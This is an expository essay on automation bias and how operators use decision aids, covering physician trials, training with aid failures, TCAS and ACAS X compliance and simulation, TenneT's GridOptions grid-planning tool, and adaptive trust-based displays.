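Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that training was not enough, but it can't show whether training helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomised trial, in which all 60 physicians had also been trained. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to give flawed advice to both trained and untrained physicians. The 2025 trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

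In their reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. This is a fair objection to calling the result automation bias, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. In the aircraft identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. But the objection matters more for explaining the problem than for dealing with it, because a hospital that installs an aid adds a source of advice that can repeat the same mistake to every doctor who asks.

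Other studies suggest that instruction helps somewhat but not enough. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* nevertheless concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which occurs in experts as well as beginners. These findings are compatible if instruction weakens the bias without removing it. In a small teaching pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do before using a chatbot, but they still could not reliably tell when it was helping them and when it was misleading them.

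Experience in the job also gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

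### Practising with failures

Most new users of a good aid will see only correct suggestions at first. If an aid is wrong once in 500 cases, a trainee who works through 100 cases has only an 18 percent chance of seeing a mistake. Instructors who want trainees to experience failures therefore have to include failures in the exercises.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether letting trainees experience an aid's failures works better than a warning alone. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all of the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

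In the test that followed, the aid handled most faults correctly, then missed two and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Only warned about failures | Also practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practising with faults that the alarm missed greatly reduced students' errors of omission the first time the alarm missed a fault in the test. These students also checked the system's data more often when no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the other students. The other students had caught up by the second miss because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Practice lets operators learn it in an exercise, where overlooking a fault does no harm.

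The practice did not reduce errors of commission. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault did not become more suspicious of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same research group that found the reverse. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include failures of each function. For a hospital aid that detects deterioration and recommends a dose, some exercises should have the aid miss a deterioration and others should have it recommend a wrong dose.

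Experiencing a wrong diagnosis can reduce errors of commission. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a newer version of the spacecraft simulation with 88 students. Half of them encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the aid gave all of them one at the end. Two of the 44 who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis followed the final one (4.5 percent), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4 percent).

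The early failure also lowered the students' trust in the aid, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking remained nearly complete even after it returned. This is encouraging, since training would be of little use if its effect disappeared once operators trusted the aid again. But the longest sessions included only two hours of work with the aid, so they can't show whether the effect lasts for months.

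Eleven students in all followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened all the data they needed to see that it was wrong. Afterwards, four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Making operators open the evidence before they accept advice would not have helped these five students. An instructor could instead ask trainees to say what each reading shows and whether it fits the diagnosis.

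Neither experiment's results show how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so practice with failures might have caused some disuse. In the second experiment, students who had met an early failure checked more data but did not take significantly longer, which suggests that any harm was small. The risk of disuse may be greater when the aid fails far more often in training than in real work. A trainee who sees it fail in one exercise out of five may expect the same on the job, so instructors should tell trainees how often it fails in real work.

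### Why experience on the job may not teach the same lesson

The failures in the spacecraft simulation were easy to recognise because the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair. In medicine, a patient may recover despite bad advice or die despite good advice, so a doctor can see that the aid is wrong only by comparing many patients.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians make this comparison. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

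In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. The correct rating was therefore 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
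| Effective drug: average rating (correct rating 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct rating 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians acted on the labels and still believed them after seeing 60 outcomes. When the drug was effective, about 5 fewer patients per 30 recovered in the "less sensitive" group than if physicians had treated that group as often as the other. When the drug was useless, the physicians also failed to notice.

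The way they used the drug helps explain why. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the others. About 70% of treated patients recovered in each group, so physicians saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second, which could seem to confirm the labels. Untreated patients recovered just as often, but physicians had to look at them too to see that the drug was useless. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have rated that percentage instead of the difference the drug made.

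Vinas and colleagues point out that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the AI's label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. They might have questioned an aid described as experimental, and specialists with research training might have done better. The researchers also recruited online and relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors. But real outcomes usually arrive later and are harder to interpret, so learning from them could be more difficult than in this study.

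A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will discover an aid's mistakes by using it. Somebody has to count outcomes for treated and untreated patients with each label and show the doctors the results. Even this may fail if doctors follow the labels closely. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. Testing the labels may require a trial that assigns treatment at random.

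### Keeping the skill to work without the aid

Operators also get less practice when an aid does the difficult part of the work, yet they have to take over in the rare cases it can't handle, which are often the hardest. In experiments described in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, people who had worked with the most automated aid had trouble when they returned to manual work. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises the possibility that people's skills decline without their noticing.

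The most discussed medical example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues found in 2025 that doctors detected less without AI after they had used it routinely.

The doctors may not have lost any skill. The study was observational, so the patients examined before the AI arrived may have differed from those examined afterward. If doctors later used AI mainly for higher-risk patients, those they examined without it would have had fewer growths to find. A heavier workload could also have lowered detection. Even if AI use was the cause, doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, because they were used to the software marking suspicious areas for them. Regular practice without AI might correct either problem, but it should restore attention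 much faster than skill.

How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often operators work without the aid. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors find growths in 30 percent of patients before AI arrives, 36 percent when using it, and 25 percent when it is later switched off. Compared with before AI arrived, doctors make 6 more detections per 100 patients when it is on and 5 fewer when it is off, so it increases detections overall if it is on for more than about 45 percent of examinations. A clinic where the AI is nearly always available would therefore still benefit, but its doctors would be poorly prepared for a breakdown or a job elsewhere. They might also become worse at noticing what the AI misses.

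The obvious remedy is to schedule some work without the aid and record the results. The record matters as much as the practice because operators may not notice their own decline. A department could have each doctor work one session a month unaided, chosen at random so that the cases are comparable over time. Patients in those sessions would go without any benefit the AI provides. Where that is unacceptable, doctors can use recorded cases or a simulator instead.

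### Giving the aid the last word

Drills suit situations in which the operator has to respond correctly within seconds, but they make sense only if there is a settled rule about what to do. In aviation, the rule is that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when a controller's instruction contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The Überlingen collision shows what can happen when the written guidance doesn't settle which instruction takes priority.

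The rule is easy to defend for TCAS. As BFU argued after Überlingen, a crew has no better basis for a decision than the advisory in the time available. The controller may be looking at older data. Most importantly, the other crew may be obeying a coordinated advisory, so a pilot who follows their own judgment, however reasonable, may fly into the other aircraft's path. An unnecessary climb or descent usually does little harm by comparison.

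Even occasional disobedience raises the risk considerably. For TCAS version 7.1, Espindle and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.59 percent with full compliance and 9.61 percent when one crew ignored its advisory. If one crew ignored its advisory in a tenth of encounters, the average would be 0.9 × 1.59 + 0.1 × 9.61 = 2.4 percent, about one and a half times the ratio with full compliance.

Actual compliance appears to be much lower than that. In Drozdowski and Michalski's radar study, pilots were following only 55 percent of first advisories even after 12 seconds. This figure is provisional, and it doesn't show how many pilots disobeyed on purpose or how often a controller had given a conflicting instruction.

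An airline has to know why its pilots don't comply with TCAS advisories before it changes its training. More drills should help pilots who respond late or weakly. Pilots who fly the wrong way need practice with the display and the exact words of the advisory. But a pilot who saw the other aircraft and decided the advisory was unnecessary already knows the manoeuvre, and needs to learn why their own view is a poor basis for overruling TCAS. One reason is that the other crew may be manoeuvring too.

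The drills should also include a controller who contradicts the advisory, so that pilots practise putting TCAS first as well as flying the manoeuvre. The Boeing crew's simulator exercises before Überlingen did not include this conflict. Controllers need to practise too, because the rule works badly if they keep giving instructions to a crew that is following an advisory.

Practice with failures needs more care here, because pilots who regularly met wrong advisories in the simulator might learn to hesitate, which the rule is meant to prevent. They can safely practise with missed traffic instead, such as an aircraft without a working transponder, which TCAS can't detect. Bahner and colleagues found that practice with missed faults made people watch more closely without making them more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. If pilots react the same way, such exercises would teach them to keep looking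 outside and still obey "climb" at once.

### Giving the operator the last word

Medicine follows the opposite rule, in which the aid advises and the clinician decides. Vinas and colleagues note that under the European Union's AI Act, people are expected to oversee AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare and to accept or reject its output. The rule was also popular with a panel of staff, patients and students at Geneva's university hospital. When Bjelogrlic and colleagues asked them what transparency required of AI, 84 percent rated human review of automated decisions as critical, a higher share than for any other requirement. The panel was a small group of volunteers, so the percentage is weak evidence about other hospitals.

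There are good reasons for the rule. A clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and learn facts the software was never given. The right treatment also depends on what the patient wants, and even an aid that predicts disease accurately may have no information about that. The clinician usually has time to check the advice, at least outside emergencies, and other patients' safety does not usually depend on the clinician accepting it.

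However, the rule doesn't guarantee better decisions. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that human review of AI output relies on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people kept a wrong answer despite right advice in about 14 of every 100 cases, and kept a right answer despite wrong advice in about 10. Always following the aid would therefore have produced about 4 more correct decisions per 100.

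This is a reason not to let people overrule those aids, but only if the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the aids are as accurate in practice as they were in the data. Letting operators decide would do less harm overall if following wrong advice were more than about 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. Many of the people in the data were not professionals, and none could examine a patient. A hospital should make the same calculation for its own clinicians, since the result could easily be the opposite.

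The way a hospital applies the rule can also change how well clinicians review advice. *Check the box!* cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. A clinician who is responsible for the diagnosis may therefore check more carefully than one who only has to confirm that they read the advice. Adding a second reviewer is less promising, because crews in another of these simulations were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Responsibility also doesn't help a clinician who has 30 seconds per case, and the hospital could then blame them for mistakes they had no realistic chance to prevent.

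The choice does not have to be the same for every decision. An infusion pump could block a dose ten times the usual maximum until a second person confirms it, but leave ordinary doses to the nurse. A hospital could let doctors order extra tests whenever they disagree with an aid, but require a written reason for cancelling a test that it recommends. This rule makes sense where missing a disease is much worse than doing an unnecessary test, but it would be a poor one for biopsies that carry serious risks.

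Any rule about who has the last word has to cover cases in which the aid gives no alert. When TCAS gives none, the controller's instructions stand, and the crew still has to look out for other aircraft. A doctor needs equally clear guidance on whether a missing alert means that the software found no danger, lacked the data to judge or was switched off.

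## Choosing between explanation, stability and training

Once designers have settled who decides, they must divide limited time and money between explaining the advice, keeping it stable and training people to use it. Each can make the others work better or worse, so choosing them separately is a mistake.

### How the remedies affect one another

Explanations take time to read. Ten seconds of reading on each of 300 scans takes a radiologist 50 minutes a day, which leaves less time for the scans themselves. Training can provide some of the explanation before the decision. A pilot who has learned in a classroom that the other aircraft normally gets the opposite instruction doesn't need to read it in the cockpit. Conversely, a label on the screen can replace a lesson that operators would forget before they needed it.

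Stability makes an aid easier to learn. If an aid has a weakness that shows up in one case in 50, an operator who handles 100 cases a month will meet it about twice between monthly updates and about 24 times between yearly ones. An update can also make earlier training wrong, for example by moving the aid's mistakes to scans that radiologists had learned not to check. Retraining 200 operators for two hours each takes 400 working hours, which is a good reason to release ordinary improvements together, though corrections to dangerous faults shouldn't wait for the next batch.

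However, steady advice can hide growing doubt. The hospital alert, for example, turns on above a score of 60 and off below 40. If a patient's score drifts down from 75 to 41, the screen shows "treat" the whole time, and the doctor can't see that the case for treatment has almost gone. When the score reaches 39, the change looks sudden and arbitrary. The display could keep showing "treat" but add that the score is falling and that the advice will change below 40. This note should change in coarse steps, or the flicker that the designer removed from the advice will come back in the explanation.

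A model's reasons can vary even when its advice doesn't. A language model might recommend the same antibiotic in five runs but give a different reason each time. Those reasons wouldn't help a doctor much in learning when to doubt the model, so testers should compare the reasons as well as the recommendations across runs.

An optimised policy can be steadier than written rules but harder to explain. ACAS X differs from TCAS in both ways. The difficulty of explaining it matters little to pilots, who have no time to read reasons during an encounter. It matters more to accident investigators and instructors, who can point only to a comparison of calculated scores, not to a rule. Instructors can still teach pilots what ACAS X does in common encounters.

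### Five facts to establish first

Five facts about the decision largely determine how much of each remedy to use.

| Fact | How to measure it | How it affects the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | The deadline minus the time the action takes | With only seconds, reasons belong in training and not on the screen |
| Cost of checking the advice | Time operators need to check it, and the share of errors they catch | Explanation helps most when it makes checking cheap |
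| Whether the action can be undone | The cost and delay of going back | The harder it is to undo, the more evidence operators need before acting |
| How often the aid is wrong | Error rates on local cases, separately for each kind of advice | Frequent errors justify more checking, or a better aid |
| How often operators meet such cases | Cases per operator per year | Rare cases need repeated drills or instructions on the screen |

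The time to decide can be much shorter than the time before the harm occurs. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment an action can start and still take effect before the deadline. If an overloaded power line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and rerouting the power takes 8, the operators have 12 minutes to decide, including the time they spend reading the explanation and talking to colleagues.

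The cost of checking, the error rate and the possibility of undoing the action belong in one calculation. A check is worthwhile when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an aid is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and a check that takes a doctor one minute per case catches half of the errors. Doctors then spend 100 minutes on checks for each error caught, so the check is worthwhile only if that error would have done more harm than the loss of that time. A wrongly ordered blood test probably would not do that much harm, but a wrong operation would do far more. Any correct advice that doctors reject because of the check also counts against it.

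Whether an action can be undone also affects when the aid should change its advice. Before a surgeon makes the first cut, a change from "operate" to "wait" does little harm, so the design should allow it. After the cut, the same change could leave the patient worse off than either operating or waiting from the start. A designer can therefore set a low penalty for changing the advice before the action starts and a higher one after it.

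If a case is rare and urgent, operators have to practise the response at intervals, because they won't have time to look it up. If it is rare but develops slowly, a short instruction on the screen is more dependable than a course they took two years ago. In common cases, operators can learn from experience, but only if they find out whether the advice was right.

### A cockpit, a reading room and a control room

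The five facts look very different in the three settings below.

| | Collision advisory | Scan reading | Power-grid planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About 5 seconds | Minutes | Minutes to a day |
| Checking the advice | Hardly possible | Look at the scan again | Simulate the plan |
| Undoing the action | Only with another manoeuvre | Easy for an extra test, hard for a missed cancer | Usually possible, unless a line has already disconnected |
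| Errors by the aid | Too rare to justify hesitation | Vary between hospitals | Depend partly on the forecast |
| How often operators meet it | Years apart | Daily | Whenever congestion threatens |

Fixed wording, strong stability and a drilled response suit the collision advisory. Drozdowski and Michalski's radar data contained about one advisory per 6,600 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would meet one about every nine years, far too rarely to learn from experience. Any explanation has to come in training, in the debriefing, or in the roughly 13 seconds between the traffic advisory and the resolution advisory. The system must still be able to reverse an advisory when the danger is great enough, as the Überlingen collision showed.

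A radiologist has time to make an independent first reading and then check the aid's evidence. Recording the first reading adds only a few seconds, since the radiologist has to look at the scan anyway. But a first reading can make decisions worse when the aid is better than its users, as the trial by Everett and colleagues suggests. A department should therefore drop it if its own figures show that it causes more harm, by leading radiologists to keep wrong first answers, than it prevents, by stopping them from following wrong advice. The aid should show evidence that the radiologist can verify quickly, such as the outline of a suspected tumour beside the same area on last year's scan. It should give the same answer whenever someone reopens the scan, and after an update the department should show radiologists examples where the aid's advice has changed.

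The same reading room may need a different design for another disease. Treatment for a suspected stroke can't wait for a doctor to finish a long comparison, so fixed wording and a practised response matter more. The designer should work out the five facts for each kind of decision rather than for the whole profession.

### Choosing a plan for the Dutch power grid

Operators in a power-grid control room often have time to compare several plans. One of their tasks is to prevent congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. They can pay power stations to change their output or, much more cheaply, change how lines connect at substations to reroute power. Because the lines can be connected in a huge number of combinations, TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, developed a tool called GridOptions to search through them.

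*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a version of the tool that covers nine substations. It uses the next day's forecasts to calculate the load on the lines for each permitted arrangement of the substations, both with everything working and with any one part out of service. A plan specifies which arrangement to use at each time of day. The tool penalizes each plan for heavy loads and for switching between arrangements, then finds the plans with the lowest total penalty.

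The switching cost favours steady plans, as the reversal cost does in ACAS X. But the designers of ACAS X settled on one set of costs, while GridOptions tries many. Suppose plan A switches once and leaves the busiest line at 96 percent of its limit, and plan B switches four times and leaves it at 87 percent. If each switch counts as much as w percentage points of load, plan B is cheaper when

87 + 4w < 96 + w

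which means when w is less than 3. A pilot has no time to think about w, but a grid operator does. GridOptions therefore offers plans that suit different values and lets the operator decide whether nine points of spare capacity are worth three more switches.

Operators compare the plans in a table that shows each plan's highest load and the number of substations to change at each time of day, with overloads in red. They can then open the detailed loads and a drawing of the switches. The consequences of each plan serve as its explanation, and operators can check them without knowing how the program found the plan. According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

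The program could produce 20 to 30 new plans for each day, but the first version in use did not, because the calculations took too long and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT instead gave operators a fixed shortlist, to be updated perhaps once a month after the team had gone through the new plans with them. For each day, the program only recalculates how the plans on the shortlist would perform. If a new plan takes ten minutes to study, 20 new plans would take more than three hours every evening, but monthly updates would take that time only once a month. However, the shortlist may not contain the best plan for an unusual day.

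Faster software would solve only part of this problem. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a method that produced day-ahead plans in four to seven minutes on TenneT's historical data. Operators using such a method would no longer have to wait for the plans, but they would still have to learn them.

### What grid operators have tested

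*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two needed help only with the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Their average score on a questionnaire about trust and acceptance was 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate.

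Only three of the eight rated workload and usability, after a few tasks they could carry out in their own way. The researchers had chosen two of them because they did so well on the first tasks. The three gave the tool an average usability score of 92 out of 100 and a workload score of zero. A beginner, or an operator on a stressful night, might find the tool much harder to use.

These operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the switches because they already knew which ones to change. This is the hoped-for benefit of a fixed shortlist, but it could become dangerous after an update, when an operator might skip the drawing for a new plan that looks like an old one. The designer could mark new plans clearly and require operators to open the drawing the first few times they use one.

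The evaluation included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice, so it can't show whether operators would notice. This matters because *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) claims that GridOptions reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance by showing evidence for and against several options. The claim is plausible, since an operator who compares plans can't simply accept or reject one. But all the plans rely on the same forecast, and if that forecast underestimates the output of solar parks, every plan may look safer than it is, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

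TenneT employees helped to design and evaluate the tool, so an independent test would be valuable. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool covers only a small part of the Dutch grid and is too slow for use closer to real time. Evidence from operators is scarce for other tools too. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* presents a way to test another grid aid and discusses lessons from a single pilot participant.

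### What is still a proposal

GridOptions gives advice in one direction, from the program to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a successor that operators could steer. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, they asked operators to think aloud as they worked. They found that forecasts become more certain as the moment of action approaches, but time pressure grows. They therefore propose three ways of working:

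- A day ahead, the operator and the program prepare separate groups of plans for different weather forecasts, without committing to any of them.
- During the day, they build a set of plans with actions that operators can add in stages if congestion gets worse.
- After a sudden failure, the operator limits the search to one region and a few minutes of computing, then chooses a single plan.

The program would keep testing the chosen plan against new forecasts and alert the operator when the plan no longer worked well enough. The alert should give a reason the operator can check, such as "Plan 4 now overloads the northern line at 14:00 because the solar forecast has risen", because "Plan 4 replaced by plan 7" would leave the operator to search for the reason. The old plan should stay on the screen beside the new one so that the operator can judge whether the improvement is worth the switch.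 Koster and colleagues present a prototype of the screen but no test of it with operators.

Their proposal and the evaluation of GridOptions both received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project's year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and procedures for assessing operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the testing into two campaigns.

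One part of the project's software tries to predict when an AI agent is about to fail, which could help operators know when to look elsewhere for a plan. In a February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), the project's coordinator scheduled the integration of the grid software at the French grid operator RTE for April 2026, with further releases until the project ends in March 2027. Tests with operators would still be needed to find out whether the software leads to better decisions, because integration would only show that its parts work together.

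### Varying the amount of information

A designer can vary the amount of explanation between operators and over time. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that shows more or less information depending on its estimate of the operator's trust and workload.

They tested it with a simple online game. Participants had to search 15 buildings as fast as possible, choosing light or heavy armour before each one. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, but 23 if gunmen were inside. Heavy armour always took 7 seconds. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and a robot that was right 70 percent of the time recommended which armour to wear. At the lowest level of information, participants saw only the robot's finding and recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected, and the highest also included seven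 thermal images from inside the building.

Akash and colleagues first used data from 196 participants, who saw each level for a whole mission, to build a model of how trust and workload change. The model can't observe either directly. It infers trust from whether people follow the recommendation and workload from how long they take to respond. It then chooses the level of information that should give the best total score over time:

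total score = ζ × decision score + (1 − ζ) × speed score

The decision score penalises the seconds lost because of the armour choice, and the speed score penalises the time taken to choose. The weight ζ (zeta) sets their relative importance. With equal weights, the model mostly recommended the middle level and never recommended the thermal images, because the images took too long to examine. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it recommended the images when trust was probably very high, to stop people from following the robot blindly.

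Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 participants in the analysis, compared these policies with fixed levels of information. People made the best decisions but responded most slowly when they were always shown the images. The adaptive policies fell between the highest and lowest fixed levels on both decision quality and response time. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with the middle fixed level but took longer.

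So the designer can use ζ to trade accuracy for speed, but this doesn't show that estimating trust is useful. Showing the images for half of the buildings, chosen at random, would probably also give results between the two extremes. A fair test would compare the adaptive policy with a random one that shows the images equally often.

The estimate of trust is also crude. In the model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 98 percent of the time and people with low trust reject it more than 99 percent of the time, so "trust" means little more than agreement. Someone who rejects a recommendation because the images clearly show a gunman will look like someone who distrusts the robot.

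### Is an adaptive display itself unstable?

An operator who has learned to look for the images may lose time when they disappear, or take their absence to mean that there is nothing to see. This would replace unstable advice with an unstable display. Akash and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Their policies sometimes changed the level of information rapidly from one building to the next, but the model was trained only on missions in which the level stayed the same. They suggest retraining it on data that include such changes. That could make its predictions more accurate, but operators would still have to cope with a changing screen.

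One reply to the objection is that the recommendation stays the same and only the supporting information changes. This is fair if the recommendation always appears in the same place and the display changes only between cases. The designer can also require a large change in estimated trust before the display changes, or keep the display fixed and let operators open the details themselves. But operators who trust the aid too much may be the least likely to open them.

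A fixed rule might be better still, showing the images whenever the robot recommended light armour and never when it recommended heavy armour. In the game, a recommendation of light armour was wrong 30 percent of the time, so following it took an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds. Heavy armour took 7, so participants who saw only the recommendation should have ignored it and worn heavy armour. A participant who could read the images perfectly would have needed only 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 seconds, a saving of 2.8. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the images could save at most 1.2 seconds. The rule would therefore be best if examining the images took 2 seconds. Akash and colleagues did not test it, but participants could have learned it in a minute, and it doesn't require an estimate of anyone's trust.

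## Testing a remedy before and after it enters service

Arithmetic can suggest that a display rule will work, as it did for the armour game, but it can't show what people will do with the display. Testing usually starts with computer simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. It then moves to real operators in a simulator, randomised trials and monitoring in service, and a remedy that passes one of these tests can still fail the next.

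### Simulating near-collisions

Airliners almost never come close to colliding, so engineers have to simulate encounters to compare two collision avoidance systems. This requires an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are near each other. Katz and colleagues explain that engineers rebuilt these models before work on ACAS X began, using nine months of radar tracks that covered much of the continental United States.

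Each model first draws a starting situation, such as the height, speed and climb rate of both aircraft, and then draws how these change from one moment to the next. The variables have to depend on each other as they do in real traffic. High-flying aircraft tend to be fast, for example, so a model that drew height and speed independently would produce encounters that never happen. The two flight paths may also depend on each other, because a controller who turns one aircraft considers the other. For aircraft flying visually without a controller, the model draws the paths independently.

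The simulator runs each encounter with and without the collision avoidance system. It counts a near-collision when the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The standard safety measure is then

risk ratio = (near-collisions not prevented + near-collisions caused) / near-collisions without the system

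Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision without the system. With it, 15 of them still do, and the system causes 5 more near-collisions in encounters that would have been safe. The risk ratio is 20 out of 1,000, or 2 percent. A system that failed to prevent 5 and caused 15 would have the same ratio but would endanger three times as many flights that had been safe. Testers therefore need to count the near-collisions a system fails to prevent separately from those it causes.

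Counting the near-collisions a system fails to prevent separately from those it causes can change how two systems compare. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, simulated TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa in eight sets of 50,000 encounters, running each encounter 20 times with different sensor errors. In the most complex encounters, where the aircraft both turned and changed vertical speed, TCAS failed to prevent 3,930 near-collisions out of a million runs that were heading for one, and ACAS Xa failed to prevent 3,430. Out of a million runs that would have been close but harmless, TCAS caused 338 near-collisions and ACAS Xa caused 485.

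ACAS Xa therefore prevented 500 more near-collisions than the other system and caused 147 more. If harmless close encounters are more than about 3.4 times as common as dangerous ones, the extra near-collisions it causes outnumber the extra ones it prevents, so testers need to know how common each kind of encounter is. The test doesn't establish which system is better, because Stroeve invented the encounters instead of drawing them from a model of real traffic, and the version tested was not the final one.

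Official studies of ACAS Xa used models of real traffic, typically with 100,000 to a million encounters in each subset. In a 2022 study based on European traffic, ACAS Xa had a safety benefit over TCAS of 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed their advisories. That is much less than the 59 percent in the tuning study by Holland and colleagues, which used American traffic and an earlier version of the system.

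If a near-collision occurs in one of every million encounters, a million simulated encounters will produce about one, too few to compare two systems. Testers can make dangerous encounters 1,000 times as common in the simulation and then weight each near-collision by 1/1,000 when estimating the rate. The same number of runs will then produce about 1,000 near-collisions without biasing the estimate.

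Testers can also have a program search for failures, as Lee and colleagues did for ACAS X. They looked for the most likely failures because a simulator can nearly always produce an unavoidable one, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Mathematical proof can rule out failures completely, but usually only for a simplified model or part of the system.

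### When simulated pilots respond late or not at all

Simulated pilots normally follow an International Civil Aviation Organization standard. They respond to the first advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds, accelerating at 0.25 g, or at 0.35 g when an advisory reverses or calls for a faster climb or descent. Stroeve simulated less reliable pilots instead. The table shows how many near-collisions remained per 10,000 complex encounters that were heading for one.

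| How the pilots respond | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow the standard | 39 | 34 |
| Both always respond, but timing and strength vary | 46 | 49 |
| Each crew ignores 10% of first advisories but may follow later ones | 76 | 95 |
| Each crew ignores 10% of first advisories and all later ones in those encounters | 195 | 211 |
| One crew never responds | 333 | 398 |

ACAS Xa did better than TCAS with standard pilots. When the timing and strength of pilots' responses varied around roughly the same average, it kept its advantage only in simpler encounters. Stroeve suggests that the optimisation may have fitted ACAS Xa too closely to the conditions its developers assumed. The pilots mattered far more than the choice of system. The two systems differ by at most about 25 percent in any row, while near-collisions are 8 to 12 times as common in the last row as in the first.

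Many validation studies simulate only the first and last rows and combine them:

risk = R × (risk if both crews respond) + (1 − R) × (risk if one crew never responds)

R is the share of advisories that pilots follow. For TCAS with R at 90 percent, the formula gives 0.9 × 39 + 0.1 × 333 = 68 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters. But when Stroeve had each crew ignore 10 percent of advisories, the simulation gave 195. The formula leaves out the one encounter in a hundred in which neither crew responds, which adds 100 near-collisions. It also accounts for only one crew failing to respond, although either crew may do so.

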